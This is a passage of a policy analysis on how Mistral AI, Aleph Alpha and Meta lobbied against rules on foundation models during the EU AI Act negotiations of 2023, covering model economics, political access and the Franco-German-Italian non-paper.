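# Lobbying by Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta against rules on AI models

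## Models, applications and the economics of an interchangeable product

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. By the time negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, much of the debate had moved to a newer product, the large language model, which learns patterns from enormous quantities of text and can write, summarise, translate or code on request. Companies can build thousands of different products on one such model, so lawmakers had to decide whether to place legal duties on the companies that develop models, the companies that turn them into products, or both. California's legislature faced the same choice in 2024 with the bill SB 1047.

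Three developers lobbied for rules on products and as few rules as possible on models: Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris; Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg; and Meta, the American company behind Facebook and Instagram. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME in May 2024 that the quality of the applications on the market is what matters, and that the technology beneath them "is not the one thing that can be regulated". All three companies had commercial reasons to think of models as cheap goods, but their reasons differed. The record of what each company expected is patchy, especially for 2023, when the European lobbying peaked.

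### One model, one hiring tool, one employer

Suppose a developer trains a language model. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and an employer buys the tool to decide whom to interview.

Application-level regulation places duties on whoever builds or runs a particular product or use, here the software firm and the employer. The drafts of the AI Act treated recruitment as a "high-risk" use. Under the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, for example, the software firm would have to keep technical documentation, design the tool to record events automatically, declare how accurate it is, warn of foreseeable misuse, and ensure that a person can supervise the tool and stop it if necessary. The people supervising it would need enough training to do so. The developer of the underlying model would have no duties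 under these application-level rules unless it also sold a hiring tool.

Model-level regulation places duties on whoever develops a model, whatever anyone later uses it for. Those duties may apply before the software firm has written any code. The developer might have to test the model for dangerous or discriminatory behaviour, document its training, and give information to the firms that build on it. The employer would have no duties under this kind of rule.

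A legislature can enact both kinds of rule, and the EU eventually did. But knowledge is scattered along the chain. Only the developer knows what went into the training data, while only the software firm and the employer know what job the tool is screening for and who applies. In late 2023, the government chairing the member states' negotiations set out the two options in a note to national ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It judged that they focused "on different parts of the AI value chain" but arose from the same concerns. Its proposed compromise would have required developers to give firms further down the chain enough information to meet their own duties.

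The terminology changed during the negotiations. In 2023 most people in Brussels spoke of foundation models, a Stanford University term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for roughly the same thing. It places extra duties on systemic-risk models, and it presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This kind of legal cut-off is called a compute threshold. The Act relies partly on a Code of Practice for the details of compliance, a voluntary 2025 document that shows GPAI providers one way to meet their obligations.

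Whether a developer releases its model's weights also matters for all three companies. The weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on their own servers and let customers send in questions and receive answers. Companies that release open weights let anyone download the core of the model (Fortune, 2025). In the hiring example, the software firm could build its tool on such a model without signing a contract with the developer or paying it anything, and the developer might never learn that the tool exists.

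### What a fixed cost does to a cheap product

Commoditization is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, as wheat and steel are, so that sellers compete on price and margins fall. Language models have some of the same features. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026), a post by a blogger who writes on investing, points out that many models accept requests in a common format, so a customer can switch providers at little expense. By the post's figures from early 2026, one open Chinese model cost $0.10 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word), against $3.00 for a proprietary American model that it matched on some benchmarks. The technology analyst Benedict Evans had made the broader point a year earlier, telling a London audience that model makers still had no "fundamental moat", or lasting protection against competitors, even as the four big cloud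 companies raised their yearly spending on infrastructure from over $200 billion to over $300 billion (Fortune, 2025).

A product can be very expensive to develop and still sell at a price that barely covers the cost of running it.

A compliance duty adds to the fixed cost of developing a model. If compliance costs *F* for one model, and each unit of use sells for *p* and costs *c* to serve, the developer recovers *F* after selling *F*/(*p* − *c*) units. For a hypothetical *F* of €1 million, a developer with a margin of €5 per unit needs to sell 200,000 units, and one with a margin of 10 cents needs to sell 10 million. A developer who gives the model away has no sales from which to recover *F* and must find the money elsewhere in its business.

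Pricing power widens the gap. A seller can raise its price to cover compliance if customers regard its model as irreplaceable, but will lose them if they regard it as one of ten equivalents. Having rivals that bear the same duty is of limited help, because a price war pushes prices toward the cost of serving one more customer, which a fixed cost does not change. Over time some sellers leave the market and the rest recover their costs. The remaining sellers will tend to be large, since *F* depends on the number of models and not on the number of customers.

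So the theory supports a complaint about thin margins only if the seller's volume is too low to make up for them. A small firm may struggle with *F* even if its margins are high. How much either kind of seller is affected depends on the size of *F*, which the companies and their critics disputed.

A company that earns its money from other products may choose to push the price of language models towards zero. Two products are complements when people want them together, as with printers and ink. A firm that sells ink gains when printers become cheap, and may even give printers away. Likewise, a firm that sells advertising, cloud computing or business software can gain when language models become cheap, because cheap models make its main product better or more useful. Such a firm can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, but a free release earns no revenue to offset the legal risk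 of what strangers do with the model.

### Mistral AI

Mensch, a former researcher at Google's laboratory DeepMind, founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on Meta's Llama models. Cédric O, who was France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was also on the founding team. The company raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, before it had a product. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, that autumn with open weights. The model has seven billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. Smith reported in the start-up publication Sifted that, according to the company, it performed better than Meta's Llama 2 and needed nearly 50% less computing power to run.

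Mistral never planned to give all its models away. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in early 2024 that the company used strong open models to attract developers and stronger closed ones to "sustain the business". It had begun introducing the closed models in December 2023, and it made a deal with Microsoft in February 2024. Investors valued Mistral at about $6 billion that June, although Mensch had told TIME a month earlier that it was not yet profitable. It had released six language models by then, a number that matters for any cost incurred once per model.

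Mistral's 2023 fundraising document, *mistral.ai strategic memo*, predicted that "most of the value in the emerging generative AI market" would lie in the models themselves, which is nearly the opposite of expecting models to become a commodity. The founders reasoned that training takes thousands of powerful machines and that very few people know how to do it. They saw "an oligopoly" taking shape and proposed to join it. Smith and Lewin (2023) published the memo in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* on 21 June, a week after the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models. A model developer would be expected to tell investors that value lies in models, but the memo is still the best dated evidence of Mistral's expectations at the start of the lobbying, and it describes a business with high barriers to entry. The founders also planned to compete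 on price, promising the highest ratio of quality to cost on the market.

In October 2023, during the negotiations, Mensch called Mistral's models "middleware" and "almost as a programming language", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He was talking about responsibility for harm, after journalists had found that Mistral 7B would explain how to make a bomb. Many programming languages are free, and none is worth much without the programs people write in it, but Mensch did not mention price in these remarks, so the comparison doesn't establish his view of the market.

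Mensch gave the clearest statement on price on 28 April 2024, in the investors' podcast episode 20VC's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch* (2024). Asked about commoditization, he said that a model is a central but small part of an application, and that applications differ in the data and user feedback their makers put into them. Asked later whether value would collect in the applications, he said models were getting cheaper because engineers kept compressing them and making them more efficient. He estimated that better algorithms had improved training about a hundredfold in three years, while hardware costs fell by only about 30% every two years. With competition also pushing prices down, he said, "the dollar per intelligence unit, let's say, is definitely going to reduce". He added that companies selling language models had lower margins than software companies usually do, and that free models shift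 value from the model to the tools for customising and running it.

In the same conversation, Mensch did not accept the full commodity thesis. He expected prices to fall but thought the foundational layer would keep modest margins, since value tends to collect where the hard work is. He also did not think the barriers to entry were dropping, because a newcomer still needed capital, scarce specialists and a trusted name. He was speaking to an investor about his industry, more than four months after the EU's deal, and was not making a case about the cost of regulation.

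### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple employee, started Aleph Alpha in 2019 with a colleague from the consultancy Deloitte. Its model Luminous came out in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and worked in five languages. According to Silicon Republic's *Aleph Alpha, Europe’s answer to OpenAI, just raised half a billion* (2023), the company targeted businesses and public authorities rather than consumers, and promised them explainable results and independence from American suppliers. The article appeared in November 2023, when the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, stood beside Andrulis to announce the investment.

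Only €110 million of the sum was equity, according to Bergen (2024) in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, a Bloomberg report. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from a foundation, and the rest consisted of revenue guarantees. Aleph Alpha had forecast sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made less than €1 million. By September 2024 it had 30 to 40 customers and did at least nine-tenths of its business in Germany.

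That month Andrulis gave up the race. He told Bergen that having a European language model "is not sufficient as a business model" and does not justify the investment. Aleph Alpha would go on training models, but it would now mainly sell PhariaAI, a software layer that helps companies and governments use AI regardless of who made the underlying model. The state government of Baden-Württemberg was already using an early version, which ran partly on Aleph Alpha's model and partly on Mistral's, a clear example of models as interchangeable parts. The change also made Aleph Alpha, at least in part, a seller of a complement to models, and such a firm has reason to want models to be cheap.

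Andrulis gave his reasons at a conference in October 2024, where he said that spending hundreds of millions on processors made no economic sense (BeBeez, 2024, republishing a report from Sifted). The technology giants could do it, he argued, because they treated language models as a way to strengthen their existing products and did not need a return on the models themselves. He was blunter the next day, saying that nobody yet had a functional business model for building large language models (Hersey, 2024, *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft*).

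Of the three companies, Aleph Alpha has publicly taken the bleakest view of the economics, but it did so late. In February 2023 Andrulis told Sifted that plenty of strong enterprises did not want to depend on Microsoft or Google, and he saw this as a reason to sell them a European alternative. In 2024 he told Bergen, "The world changed". He may have had private doubts during the 2023 negotiations, but his public remarks from 2024 do not prove it. Those remarks may also be a little flattering to the company, since people close to it blamed slow decisions as well as the market.

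### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* that the company released the language model Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" in July 2023. Meta calls its models open source, but the term "open weights" avoids a dispute over that label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the common definition of open source, objected that Meta restricts how people may use the models, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

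Meta released Llama 3.1 a year later. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 1047, so the model would carry extra duties in the EU but not in California.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside it in July 2024 to explain why a company would give away something so expensive. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes his main precedent. Meta had released the designs of its servers and data centres, suppliers had standardised on them, and Meta had saved billions of dollars on equipment. This is an example of complement economics, as described by someone who benefited from it. He added that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability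 to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), whereas it would for a company that sells access to its models. Zuckerberg also had a defensive motive, since he resented the limits that Apple places on Meta's apps and did not want to depend on another company's closed platform for AI.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also expected AI development to remain so competitive that giving away any one model would not give rivals a great advantage over the next best. This implies near-equal products but not thin margins, which would not have been a problem for Meta anyway because it was not selling Llama. His commitment to openness has varied since. In August 2026, Meta announced that it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026).

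The essay appeared more than seven months after the deal, so as evidence of what Meta thought during the EU negotiations it has the same weakness as the statements from Mensch and Andrulis. Meta's conduct provides some of the missing evidence. When it released Llama 2 online for free in July 2023, it had already decided that it could do without the revenue.

### The EU draft turns from uses to models

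The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few applications, put strict requirements on a list of risky ones and left most of the rest alone. A model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in this scheme. In the hiring example, the proposal would have bound the software firm and the employer but not the model's developer.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems that expressly included open-source software, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported at the time. The Czech presidency that followed softened the plan so that the high-risk requirements would no longer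 apply to such systems directly. Under the Czech text, circulated that autumn (Council of the EU, 2022), the Commission would first have to adopt an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, to specify how the requirements should apply. Before doing so, it would have to consult and assess the impact, according to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. National ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, according to another Council document (Council of the EU, 2022), and ministers adopted it on 6 December, within a week of ChatGPT's release. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog sharply critical of the industry, describes this as pushing the hard questions into the future.

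In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested classing AI systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities. The Parliament instead wrote separate rules for foundation models into a new Article 28b. It adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

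Article 28b was model-level regulation in the strict sense. It applied to the provider of a foundation model before the model reached the market, whether the provider sold access, built the model into a product or released it under a free and open-source licence. The provider had to identify and reduce what Corporate Europe Observatory quotes as "reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights", the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks it could not remove. It had to check its training data for suitability and bias, and involve independent experts in assessing the model's performance, safety and security. It had to limit energy use, write documentation clear enough for downstream firms to meet their own obligations, run a quality-management system and enter the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models, which produce text,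 images or other content, also had to make clear to people that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The law firm Sidley advised its clients in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that the article did not cover firms that only used a foundation model, though the high-risk rules might still apply to them. Under the Parliament's draft, the developer, the software firm and the employer would therefore all have had duties relating to the hiring tool.

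The vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text. Companies and governments try to influence the result by writing to the negotiators or visiting them, and often circulate non-papers, which are informal, non-binding position documents. Article 28b was now one of three texts under negotiation, and the other two were less strict on model developers.

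## The campaign in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, June to November 2023

Opposition to Article 28b became public within weeks, when about 150 European companies warned in an open letter in June 2023 that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" (quoted by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Social Europe). They objected in particular to the treatment of foundation models. They predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" and excessive legal liability for companies "developing and implementing" these models, and a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States (quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory).

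René Obermann, who chaired the aircraft and defence manufacturer Airbus, initiated the letter with Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia, and Cédric O, the former French minister on Mistral's founding team. With 150 signatories, the letter had a fair claim to represent European industry, but O had a financial interest in Mistral, which Article 28b would have regulated directly.

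The word "implementing" brought in firms that merely used a foundation model. Article 28b did not cover these firms and could have affected them only indirectly, perhaps through higher prices or a smaller choice of suppliers. By grouping them with the developers, the organisers gave industrial customers a reason to sign a letter about their suppliers' obligations.

### Meta's fourth column

Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format that trilogue negotiators use, which sets the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's versions of each article side by side, with a fourth column for the draft agreement. Meta headed the fourth column "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the document, along with papers from other technology companies, through freedom of information requests to the Swedish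 government, and then published it.

The watchdog argues that only an organisation with ample money and full-time lobbyists could produce such a document, and that rights groups struggle to match it. That seems right. The format also let an official who liked one of Meta's suggestions copy it straight into the working table.

Meta opposed the duty to summarise copyrighted training material, arguing that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". It also objected to reporting on the environmental impact of foundation models. Both duties would have applied to developers regardless of what anyone built with their models, so Meta was contesting individual model-level rules rather than asking lawmakers to regulate uses instead of models.

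The table is good evidence of what Meta wanted, but very little evidence that it got it. Sweden, one of the table's known recipients, was not among the governments that turned against the foundation-model rules in November.

### Mistral's access

Mensch and his co-founders started Mistral on 28 April 2023 with about fifteen other people, mostly researchers, he told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Just over two months later, company representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, to discuss generative AI, according to an article that Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published on the eve of the Parliament's final vote. Mistral had not yet released a model. Over the summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of relations with the EU, Vranken writes.

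The meeting with Viola shows how quickly Mistral gained access to the Commission, but not what it asked for or whether Viola agreed. A Commission official might well have wanted to hear from a European start-up that had just raised €105 million, even without lobbying by a former minister.

In Paris, representatives of Mistral and another French AI start-up, Dust, had dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote on Twitter afterwards that, for the first time in his life, he had made a point and then watched "the highest instance of the state" announce something based on it a week later. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner influenced the French position on the AI Act. The quotation does not fully support that reading, because Polu did not work for Mistral and the quoted words do not identify the announcement,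 which might as easily have concerned public funding as the AI Act.

In September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's government set up an advisory committee on generative AI. O and Mensch joined it, alongside representatives of Google, Meta, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes. Two members of Mistral's founding team were therefore advising the French government while it negotiated the rules for Mistral's product.

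Mistral's talks with Microsoft about a partnership overlapped with its lobbying, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

### Cédric O, from minister to adviser

O was a founding member of En Marche, Macron's political movement, according to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research institute. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and then served as junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reports that he founded a consulting company, Nopeunteo, in July 2022 and was its sole shareholder.

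When O testified on 13 May 2026, Philippe Latombe, the chairman of the same parliamentary inquiry, said that O had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through Nopeunteo in April 2023 and had advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. O did not dispute this account, which appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

Others have described O's job differently. The Prairie Institute's biography calls him a "non-executive co-founder", while Corporate Europe Observatory calls him Mistral's main lobbyist. Fortune also reported at the time that O was leading the company's lobbying and was a close ally of Macron (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). The descriptions are compatible, since O could lead the lobbying without helping to manage the company.

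Cédric O wrote that the provisions on foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European large language models from emerging. The French government said that the proposed obligations were too strict. Vranken says O played "a key role" in pushing it to that position.

#### Did he change his mind?

As a minister in 2022, O had told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," even if that meant different frameworks in Europe and the United States. Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes the remark, says his views were completely different then.

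In 2026 Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, said she had understood that O's position evolved as the text developed, and that people speak somewhat differently for the state than for a company. O replied that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations. He said he had always regarded Europe's attitude to innovation as an enormous problem. In the same hearing he defended strict rules for AI products aimed at children, including those of his own new company, and objected only to regulating the technology itself.

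This reasonably answers the New York quotation. Someone can want more regulation of AI in 2022 and still reject a particular kind in 2023, and the remark was too general to commit O to rules on models.

His chronology is weaker. O testified that the provisions he objected to had entered the negotiations in September 2023, but the Parliament adopted Article 28b on 14 June, and the letter he helped to organise that month attacked the regulation of foundation models. He may have meant the later plan for extra duties on the most powerful models, since much of his testimony was about thresholds of computing power. In May 2022, the month he left office, France itself had proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act. That proposal was milder than Article 28b because it tied the obligations to possible high-risk uses, and nothing on record shows that O wrote it. But it means that the government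 in which he handled digital affairs had not ruled out regulating general-purpose AI.

#### The limits on his lobbying

French ministers who take a private job within three years of leaving office need an opinion from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), an ethics authority. O asked for one when he planned his consulting business, and the authority approved the plan with conditions in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022).

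It barred O from lobbying the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. He also could not lobby ministers still in office who had served alongside him, or his own former staff and certain other ministers' staff who still held public posts. The ban on lobbying each of those people ran for three years from the end of their working relationship with him. It also barred him from working for, advising or investing in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or made decisions about as a minister during the previous three years.

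Corporate Europe Observatory summarises these conditions as a ban on lobbying former colleagues in the government or owning shares in technology companies. This is broadly accurate about lobbying but overstates the restriction on shares. The authority prohibited stakes only in companies that O had dealt with as a minister, or that had certain close links to such companies. He could not have dealt with Mistral as a minister, because it was founded eleven months after he left office. For the technology sector in general, the authority only suggested that he consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake.

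The lobbying ban covered the ministries that mattered most for digital policy and was in force throughout the negotiations. It did not apply to O's work with the EU institutions in Brussels. It also did not mention the president, who is not a member of the government under French law. O's seat on the AI committee is harder to classify, because the government had invited him to give advice.

Whether O stayed within the limits is unresolved. French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued with O on X in November 2023 and wrote that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". That is an ethical standard stricter than the limits the authority had set. In June 2024 the authority confirmed to Electron Libre that it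 had opened a file on O. Three months later, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared his plan to start an education company and set similar limits on lobbying. It does not mention Mistral or the file, so it does not settle whether his conduct in 2023 was acceptable.

O's shareholding gave him a personal stake in the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory says that his Mistral shares have "reportedly earned him 23 million euros", but it is unclear whether he sold any or they only rose in value. There is stronger evidence that he was a shareholder. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* says Bloomberg reported it, and Latombe said so directly to O. The French state also had an interest, since its investment bank put undisclosed sums into Mistral's first two funding rounds, so officials who wanted Mistral to succeed may not have needed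 O to persuade them.

### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. The German watchdog LobbyControl documented the meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the figures in its 2024 article. Andrulis also met the whole cabinet in August 2023 at its retreat in Meseberg, the government's guest house outside Berlin.

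Few companies with annual sales below €1 million have probably had that kind of access. But the 12 conversations include meetings of every kind, and the total alone doesn't show how many concerned the AI Act. Aleph Alpha was also raising money, looking for public-sector customers and presenting itself as a national alternative to American suppliers, and Andrulis could have met a minister for any of these reasons.

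LobbyControl also obtained Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, which are better evidence because they contain an actual request. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insisted in them that lawmakers should regulate the applications of AI models and not the models themselves, and the German government took up this demand. Of everything the watchdogs have published about the two start-ups, these papers come closest to connecting a company's request with a government's later position.

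Aleph Alpha first entered the German parliament's lobby register on 17 August 2023, partway through the series of meetings, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). In the July 2026 version of its entry, the company describes its lobbying as individual conversations and events, and sometimes written statements on particular laws. It says its purpose is to convey a practical perspective and help improve the economy. The description is bland and dates from three years after the events, but it matches the methods LobbyControl found.

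The German government had its own reasons to favour Aleph Alpha, which makes it hard to tell the company's lobbying from the government's efforts to win over the company. In April 2023, two months before the first of the 12 meetings, an internal economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely. Meyer, in Fortune, called the government an "enthusiastic champion" of Aleph Alpha and noted that the national industrial giants SAP and Bosch had funded it.

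The French and German efforts came together in October, when officials from France, Germany and Italy met technology industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." He also stressed that the AI Act should stay focused on risk. Corporate Europe Observatory said he sounded like a spokesperson for the technology industry, but he was an economy minister talking about industrial policy, and his statement leaves room for rules on models. A person with knowledge of the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly come to support the French position, which suggests that France adopted it first.

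### Counting the meetings

Press reports and campaigners at the time often cited statistics about lobbying meetings. Most of these statistics come from Corporate Europe Observatory, and they cover the whole industry.

For the Parliament, the watchdog used data that Parltrack, a service that collects parliamentary records, had scraped on 12 October 2023. The data covered 51,846 lobby meetings, 12,924 of them in 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or related-file field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. They used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories, and left the category blank where they found no such information.

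This method found 277 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Civil society groups accounted for one meeting in ten. The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it depends on members of the Parliament registering their meetings and labelling them clearly. The count also stops in mid-October, before the most contentious weeks.

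Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the June vote, and the busiest month was March, with 67. Mistral did not exist in March, so the heaviest lobbying of the Parliament came mostly from older and larger companies, above all Google and Microsoft. After the vote, lobbyists turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July.

The Commission figures are less consistent. In *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 while the talks were stalled, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil society groups had 12, and academics had one. Vranken gives 86% in Social Europe, presumably from the same data. In its March 2024 article, however, the watchdog put the corporate share of high-level meetings in 2023 at 78%. In a press release that Corporate Europe Observatory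 (2024) issued that month with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, 78% is instead the proportion of senior officials who met industry.

The press release is probably badly worded. The 78% figure may be lower than the earlier 87% because it covers the full year, while the earlier figure stops in the autumn. This is possible only if the additional meetings were quite unlike the earlier ones. The corporate share was 84 out of 97 meetings, and it would fall to 78% after 11 more meetings if none were with industry, or after 30 more if half were. Officials may have made a late effort to meet people from outside industry. The watchdog may also have changed its categories, since it wrote of "industry and trade associations" in one place and "corporate interests" in the other. It did not explain the difference or publish a method for the 78%.

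Either way, industry had roughly four in five of these meetings, or more. These totals don't measure the meetings' influence or separate out Mistral, Aleph Alpha or Meta. Defending himself before the parliamentary inquiry in 2026, Mensch said that companies respond to new rules by turning to lobbyists to seek a favourable application, and that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral does, so "ce sont eux qui gagnent la partie" (they are the ones who win). The watchdog's data support him, at least on the number of lobbyists. But the start-ups' advantage was in Paris and Berlin, where no one kept a comparable count for every company.

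### The talks break down

In late October a compromise seemed close. The Parliament had dropped its demand for the same rules on every foundation model. At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators appeared to be heading for a tiered approach, with the strictest obligations for the most powerful models, which mostly belonged to companies from outside Europe.

On 5 November the Spanish government, which then held the Council's presidency, circulated a draft. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the draft would have required every developer of a foundation model to document the model's performance and limits and demonstrate compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

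The negotiators still disagreed about how to define "most powerful". The Parliament wanted the criteria written into the Act, while the Council wanted the Commission to set them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force.

Then the larger governments rejected the approach itself. According to Taylor Wessing, France, Germany and Italy in particular opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a Verfassungsblog article by the researcher Jascha Bareis, dates the deadlock to 10 November and places it in the trilogue. There were probably two meetings, since the Parliament has no seat in the Council's working groups. Its team most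 likely walked out of a separate negotiating session after the governments had stated their objections.

### What the three governments proposed

France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a non-paper on Saturday 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes it in detail.

The governments held that the risks come from how people apply AI systems and not from "the technology itself". They concluded that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI systems (finished systems such as chatbots) and their uses, but contain no rules on foundation models. In Meyer's example, the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powers it.

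The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models through a code of conduct. The code would follow principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process. Developers would publish a technical sheet on each model, including its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would oversee AI governance and draw up guidelines.

Developers would face no sanctions at first. Authorities could impose them only after repeated breaches of the code.

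In the hiring example, the software firm and the employer would still have had binding duties. The model's developer would have published a technical sheet, which the software firm could have checked to see whether anyone had tested the model for bias. If the sheet was wrong or incomplete, the developer would have faced no penalty for a first breach. Article 28b would have imposed legal duties on the developer before the model reached the market.

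Bareis argued that the governments' plan amounted to lofty principles without external checks or sanctions, and asked how a rule could be mandatory if no one enforced it. By Agence Europe's account, this is slightly overstated, because the paper provided for eventual sanctions and some kind of supervisory body. It also kept one element of model-level regulation, the technical sheets. His criticism still applies to the early period, when a developer could break the code without facing sanctions.

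The paper's opening principle closely resembles the argument in Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. Both Taylor Wessing and Bareis wrote that the three governments had acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies, and Taylor Wessing named Aleph Alpha and Mistral as the ones that feared falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Meyer, more cautiously, wrote that the motives of France and Germany were "likely a lot closer to home" than any wish to help American firms, and described the two countries' ties to the start-ups. These accounts are not fully independent, because Meyer quoted Taylor Wessing's article. None of them cites an official who said that a company had changed the government's mind.

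Officials in Berlin or Paris could also have found the argument elsewhere. The Commission had built its 2021 proposal around uses, and Microsoft had asked it in March 2023 to focus on applications, a month before Mistral was founded. Italy signed the paper too, although it had no company in the position of Mistral or Aleph Alpha in these accounts. The start-ups' access and the match between their requests and the governments' paper are both well documented. The claim that the access caused the match is an inference, though a reasonable one, especially for Germany.

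Members of the Parliament from across the political spectrum resisted the paper. Three days before it circulated, the Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei had acknowledged that leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts might unblock the talks, but called this "not the desired scenario". Axel Voss, a German conservative who in March had opposed classing ChatGPT as high-risk, also rejected the proposal. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. Europe's creative industries also wanted binding rules, mainly to make developers disclose the origin of their training data. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure".

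The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. The text replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and kept two tiers. All developers would document how their models worked, and those whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would have extra monitoring obligations. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply. Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November without reaching agreement, but it became the new basis for the talks. They had until the next trilogue on 6 December, and the European elections due in June left little time after that.

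## The argument for regulating applications instead of models

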